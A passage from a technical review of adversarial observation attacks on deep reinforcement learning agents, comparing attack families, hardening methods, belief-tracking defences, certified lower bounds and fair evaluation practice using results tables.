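| Walker2d | 4662 | 4507 | 4875 | 4833 | 997 (PA-AD) |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 918 | 4780 | 3759 | 1443 (SA-RL) |
| Ant | 5381 | 1768 | 5367 | 5114 | 2355 (PA-AD) |

On Ant, MaxDiff lowered the ordinary agent's score by 3,613 points and the SA-Reg agent's by only 253. PA-AD still lowered the SA-Reg agent's score by 3,012. The SA-Reg agent would have seemed almost safe if it had been tested only with MaxDiff. The difference may arise because SA-Reg applies its penalty in the states the agent visits during ordinary training, while an attacker that plans ahead can lead the agent to states where its policy is less stable.

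In Andam and colleagues' tests, Robust Sarsa did more damage to the Radial agents than SA-RL or PA-AD did in all three tasks, even though, by the same logic, Radial should protect best against Robust Sarsa, because both use the values of individual actions. On HalfCheetah, though, the three attacks left returns within 10 points of each other.

### No attack is reliably the strongest

Sun and colleagues had already found in 2021 that hardening an agent could widen the gap between two attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, or reverse their order. On Ant, an agent hardened with SA-Reg kept a return of 2511 under SA-RL but fell to −1296 under PA-AD. That gap of 3,807 points was more than twice the gap for an ordinary agent. On Hopper, PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL to an ordinary agent, but a PA-ATLA agent, which had trained against PA-AD, kept a return of 2521 under PA-AD and only 1529 under SA-RL.

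The 2026 evaluation by Andam and colleagues used many more attackers. They hardened agents with eight methods on each of three tasks, which produced 24 victims. Against each victim they trained 2,328 attackers: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa. The attackers within a family differed in settings such as the learning rate. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes, and the evaluation took about 33,000 CPU-hours. The table shows the number of victims to which each family did the most damage.

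| Attack | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| SA-RL | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| PA-AD | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Robust Sarsa ranked first most often, even though PA-AD had three times as many attempts. Andam and colleagues also screened candidate victims against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discarded those that did badly, which should have made Robust Sarsa look weaker.

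However, the two strongest attacks were within 100 points of each other for 15 of the 24 victims. Among the other nine, SA-RL did the most damage to four, PA-AD to three and Robust Sarsa to two. One HalfCheetah agent scored 4681 under Robust Sarsa and 4510 under PA-AD, but only 3728 under SA-RL. One Walker2d agent scored 3108 under SA-RL and 2667 under Robust Sarsa, but only 1603 under PA-AD. The evaluation is therefore stronger evidence that each attack family can find weaknesses the others miss than that Robust Sarsa is the strongest.

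The scores also leave out rare failures, because Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of episodes. An attack that made a robot fall in one episode out of five might barely change this mean.

The companion study *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) repeats the results for SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR and adds agents trained against learned attackers.

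| Task | Training | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 5401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 4294 | 2577 | 1934 | 2115 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3261 | 869 | 1452 | 896 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 6132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5781 | 1624 | 4701 | 3737 |

PA-AD wasn't the strongest attack against any of the PA-ATLA agents, which fits the 2021 result on Hopper. But training against an attacker did not reliably protect the agent from it, since the ATLA agent on HalfCheetah did worst under SA-RL. The PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d looked fairly robust under SA-RL and PA-AD, but Robust Sarsa cut its return to 1624. An attack that doesn't plan ahead can therefore expose a weakness that two planning attacks did not reveal, even after more than a thousand attempts with one of them.

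Li and colleagues' 2025 results give a different order. Across 16 hardened victims, PA-AD was the strongest attack against eight, SA-RL against five and Robust Sarsa against three. Their study and the 2026 evaluation share nine combinations of task and hardening method, and agree on the strongest attack in only two or three of them, depending on the version of WocaR. Picking one of the three attacks at random would produce about as much agreement. Which attack is strongest seems to depend on the individual victim and on how well trained the attackers are, so the task and hardening method aren't enough to predict it.

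### When the attacker exceeds the training budget

Hardening trains an agent to resist only perturbations within the training $\epsilon$. Suppose the true observation is 0.50 and the agent, trained with $\epsilon = 0.05$, has learned to take the same action for every value from 0.45 to 0.55. Its training doesn't prevent it from acting differently at 0.56, so an attacker with a budget of 0.06 may succeed where one with 0.05 fails.

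In their companion study, Andam and colleagues tested agents trained to resist attack against Robust Sarsa at several perturbation budgets. The agents had trained with a budget of 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d. Advis, the study's own method, estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary training episodes.

| Task | Training | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.075$ | $\epsilon = 0.10$ |
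|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-Reg | 1366 | 1363 | 1079 |
| Hopper | Radial | 1004 | 859 | 820 |
| Hopper | Advis | 2006 | 1613 | 1116 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 803 | 410 | 107 |
| Walker2d | Radial | 543 | 542 | 476 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 3190 | 1936 | 910 |

On Walker2d, the Advis agent lost more than two thirds of its remaining return when the budget doubled. The SA-Reg agent did better than the Radial agent at the training budget but worse at both larger budgets. On Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 250 points at the training budget but by only 37 at 0.10. These tests used one family of attacks, so they don't show whether the ranking of attacks, like the ranking of agents, changes beyond the training budget.

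### Filtering the observations

Detection and denoising can protect a victim without changing its policy, but both weaken some attacks more than others. Franzmeyer and colleagues' detector rarely caught illusory attacks, and SHIFT did far more damage than PA-AD to the Freeway agent that denoised its observations. In both cases, the observations produced by the more successful attack fitted the normal course of the game.

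Belief tracking, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, makes this consistency easy to analyse. The agent keeps a set of all the true states that could explain what it has seen:

1. Drop every state that is more than $\epsilon$ from the new observation.
2. For each action, find its lowest value among the remaining states.
3. Take the action whose lowest value is highest.
4. Predict where each remaining state leads after that action, and use these predictions as the new set.

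Suppose an object stays at 0.50 and $\epsilon$ is 0.10. If the attacker always shows 0.60, every position from 0.50 to 0.70 remains possible. If it shows 0.60 and then 0.40, only 0.50 fits both observations, so the agent knows the true position. An attacker that picks the most damaging observation at each step, ignoring earlier ones, can therefore reveal the true position. A timed attacker that shows 0.60 once and then leaves the observation alone also narrows the range, to between 0.50 and 0.60.

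The method also needs to know the attacker's budget. An attacker who shows 0.65 makes the agent rule out the true position.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested belief tracking on cart-pole agents without retraining their networks. The attacker could falsify the pole's angle and angular velocity. One attack adds the same offset throughout, and its result is the lowest return across nine offsets. The other, a worst-action attack, chooses from the same nine offsets at every step. The maximum return is 500.

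| $\epsilon$ | Ordinary agent, fixed offset | Ordinary agent, worst action | With belief tracking, fixed offset | With belief tracking, worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 330 | 141 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 488 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 500 | 140 | 191 |
| 0.15 | 17 | 371 | 9 | 87 |
| 0.20 | 33 | 15 | 9 | 30 |

Against the ordinary agent, the ranking reverses twice as the budget grows. The worst-action attack is stronger at 0.025, much weaker from 0.05 to 0.15, and stronger again at 0.20. At 0.10 it does no damage, even though the offsets available to it include all those that nearly destroyed the agent's performance when held fixed. Perhaps it pushes the cart one way and then the other, so the errors it causes cancel out, while a fixed offset keeps tipping the pole in one direction.

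With belief tracking, the fixed offset does at least as much damage as the other attack at every budget, as one would expect if the defence works better against inconsistent observations. But these results are averages over only two trained agents. When Venkatesh and colleagues tested five agents at a budget of 0.05, the fixed offset was still stronger against the ordinary agents, leaving a return of 179 compared with 403 for the other attack. With belief tracking, the two attacks left almost equal returns of 429 and 419.

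### What protection costs without an attack

A hardened agent may do worse when nobody attacks it. Li and colleagues trained agents to maximise their return under the strongest attacker that training could find. Without an attack, these agents' returns were lower than ordinary agents' by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. On Ant, the hardened agent lost almost none of its return to any attack, but its return without an attack was only 1709. Under MaxDiff it scored 1839, barely more than the ordinary agent's 1768. It clearly outperformed the ordinary agent only under Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

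Li and colleagues suggest that strong attackers make training harder by trapping the agent in safe but poor policies. They instead train the victim on false observations chosen with MaxDiff's objective. This largely avoided the loss on all four tasks, and PA-AD was the strongest attack against the resulting agents on three of those tasks.

The cost of belief tracking depends partly on the budget the agent expects. Venkatesh and colleagues measured it in a small navigation task where an ordinary agent scored 4.5. With belief tracking and pessimistic training, and no attack, the scores were:

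| Expected $\epsilon$ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without an attack | −3.1 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −21.2 | −10.9 |

The two largest budgets lowered the score the most, but the drop did not grow steadily with the budget. Each score is an average over only three trained agents, and the agents varied a lot. A different training schedule at a budget of 0.25 gave a score of 3.7, close to the 4.1 of the ordinary agents in that experiment, so the score doesn't depend only on the budget.

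In a 25-square version of the task, belief tracking lowered the average score from 7 to −687 when there was no attack. An agent that expects every observation to be up to one square off often can't rule out that it is next to a bomb, and in 70% of episodes it wandered until time ran out. Of the 500 trained agents, 268 scored lower with no attacker than against any of the 21 learned attackers.

### What a certified bound guarantees

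A certified lower bound is a return that no attack within the budget can push the victim below, whatever its objective. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, compute such bounds for agents that add random noise to their own observations. The noise blurs the difference between true and false observations. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a total $L_1$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most

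$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If returns run from 0 to 1, the expected return can't fall by more than this amount either.

| $\epsilon$ | Largest change, $\sigma = 0.05$ (Lunar Lander) | Largest change, $\sigma = 0.2$ (CartPole) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
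| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Li, Panda and Xiang report bounds for $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. By this formula, the $L_1$ bound for Lunar Lander can guarantee little more than the lowest possible return once $\epsilon$ passes 0.2. More noise extends the guarantee to larger budgets, but the agent must then act on noisier observations.

The budget also applies to the whole episode, unlike the per-step budgets in the MuJoCo tests. An attacker who changes all four cart-pole readings by 0.05 at every step uses up an $L_2$ budget of 1 after 100 steps and an $L_1$ budget of 1 after five. A certificate for $\epsilon = 1$ therefore does not cover this attack over a full game of 500 steps.

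The bounds also come from sampled episodes and hold with 99% confidence. Their derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that the effects of this perturbation carry through the rest of the episode, and they describe a 2021 proof that reduces attackers that adapt during the episode to ones that use their whole budget at the start. The assumption is safe for attacks like PA-AD only where that proof applies.

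Other certificates cover single decisions. CROP, from 2022, computes how far an observation can move before the agent's action could change. Within that distance, neither MinBest nor PA-AD can change the action at that step.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires training new attackers for each victim. In their companion study, Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with the same 432 settings against six agents hardened in different ways and picked the strongest 5% for each. The six lists shared few settings, so those that work well against one victim may fail against another and make that victim look more robust than it is. Training hundreds of attackers takes a lot of compute, but a smaller search can be nearly as effective. With up to 56 random settings for Robust Sarsa, Andam and colleagues approached the results of the full search but did not beat them.

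Attackers also need to take the defence into account. In Venkatesh and colleagues' game with 25 squares, attackers that saw only the true state left the belief-tracking agents with an average score of −159. Attackers that also saw the agent's set of possible states lowered this to −435. In the continuous version of the game, MinBest alone would have made the defence seem useless, because it left ordinary and defended agents with almost the same score, 4.1 and 4.0. An attack that searched for bad actions under each agent's own decision rule left ordinary agents with −20.8 and defended agents with 2.0.

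A victim's lowest score across all attack families matters most, since each family was the strongest against some victims. An average over attackers can hide the one that succeeds. In a five-agent example from Andam and colleagues, an agent that some attackers defeat completely ranks first by both mean and median. They recommend also reporting the average over the most damaging few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg when this average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but lost to it when more were included. If the aim is to rank the attacks themselves, each family should also get a similar amount of computation, because a family with 1,296 results has more chances to produce a low score than one with 432.

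Testing at several budgets, including some above the training budget, would show at what budget the victim fails and whether the ranking of the attacks changes. Each reported result should include the norm, whether the budget applies to one step or the whole episode, and how many steps the attacker may perturb.

A comparison between victims should also state how each one scales its inputs. The scaling can differ on the same task if each agent divides its inputs by their spread during its own training. If a velocity had a spread of 4 during one agent's training and 2 during another's, the same $\epsilon$ on the scaled inputs lets the attacker shift the first agent's velocity reading by twice as much.
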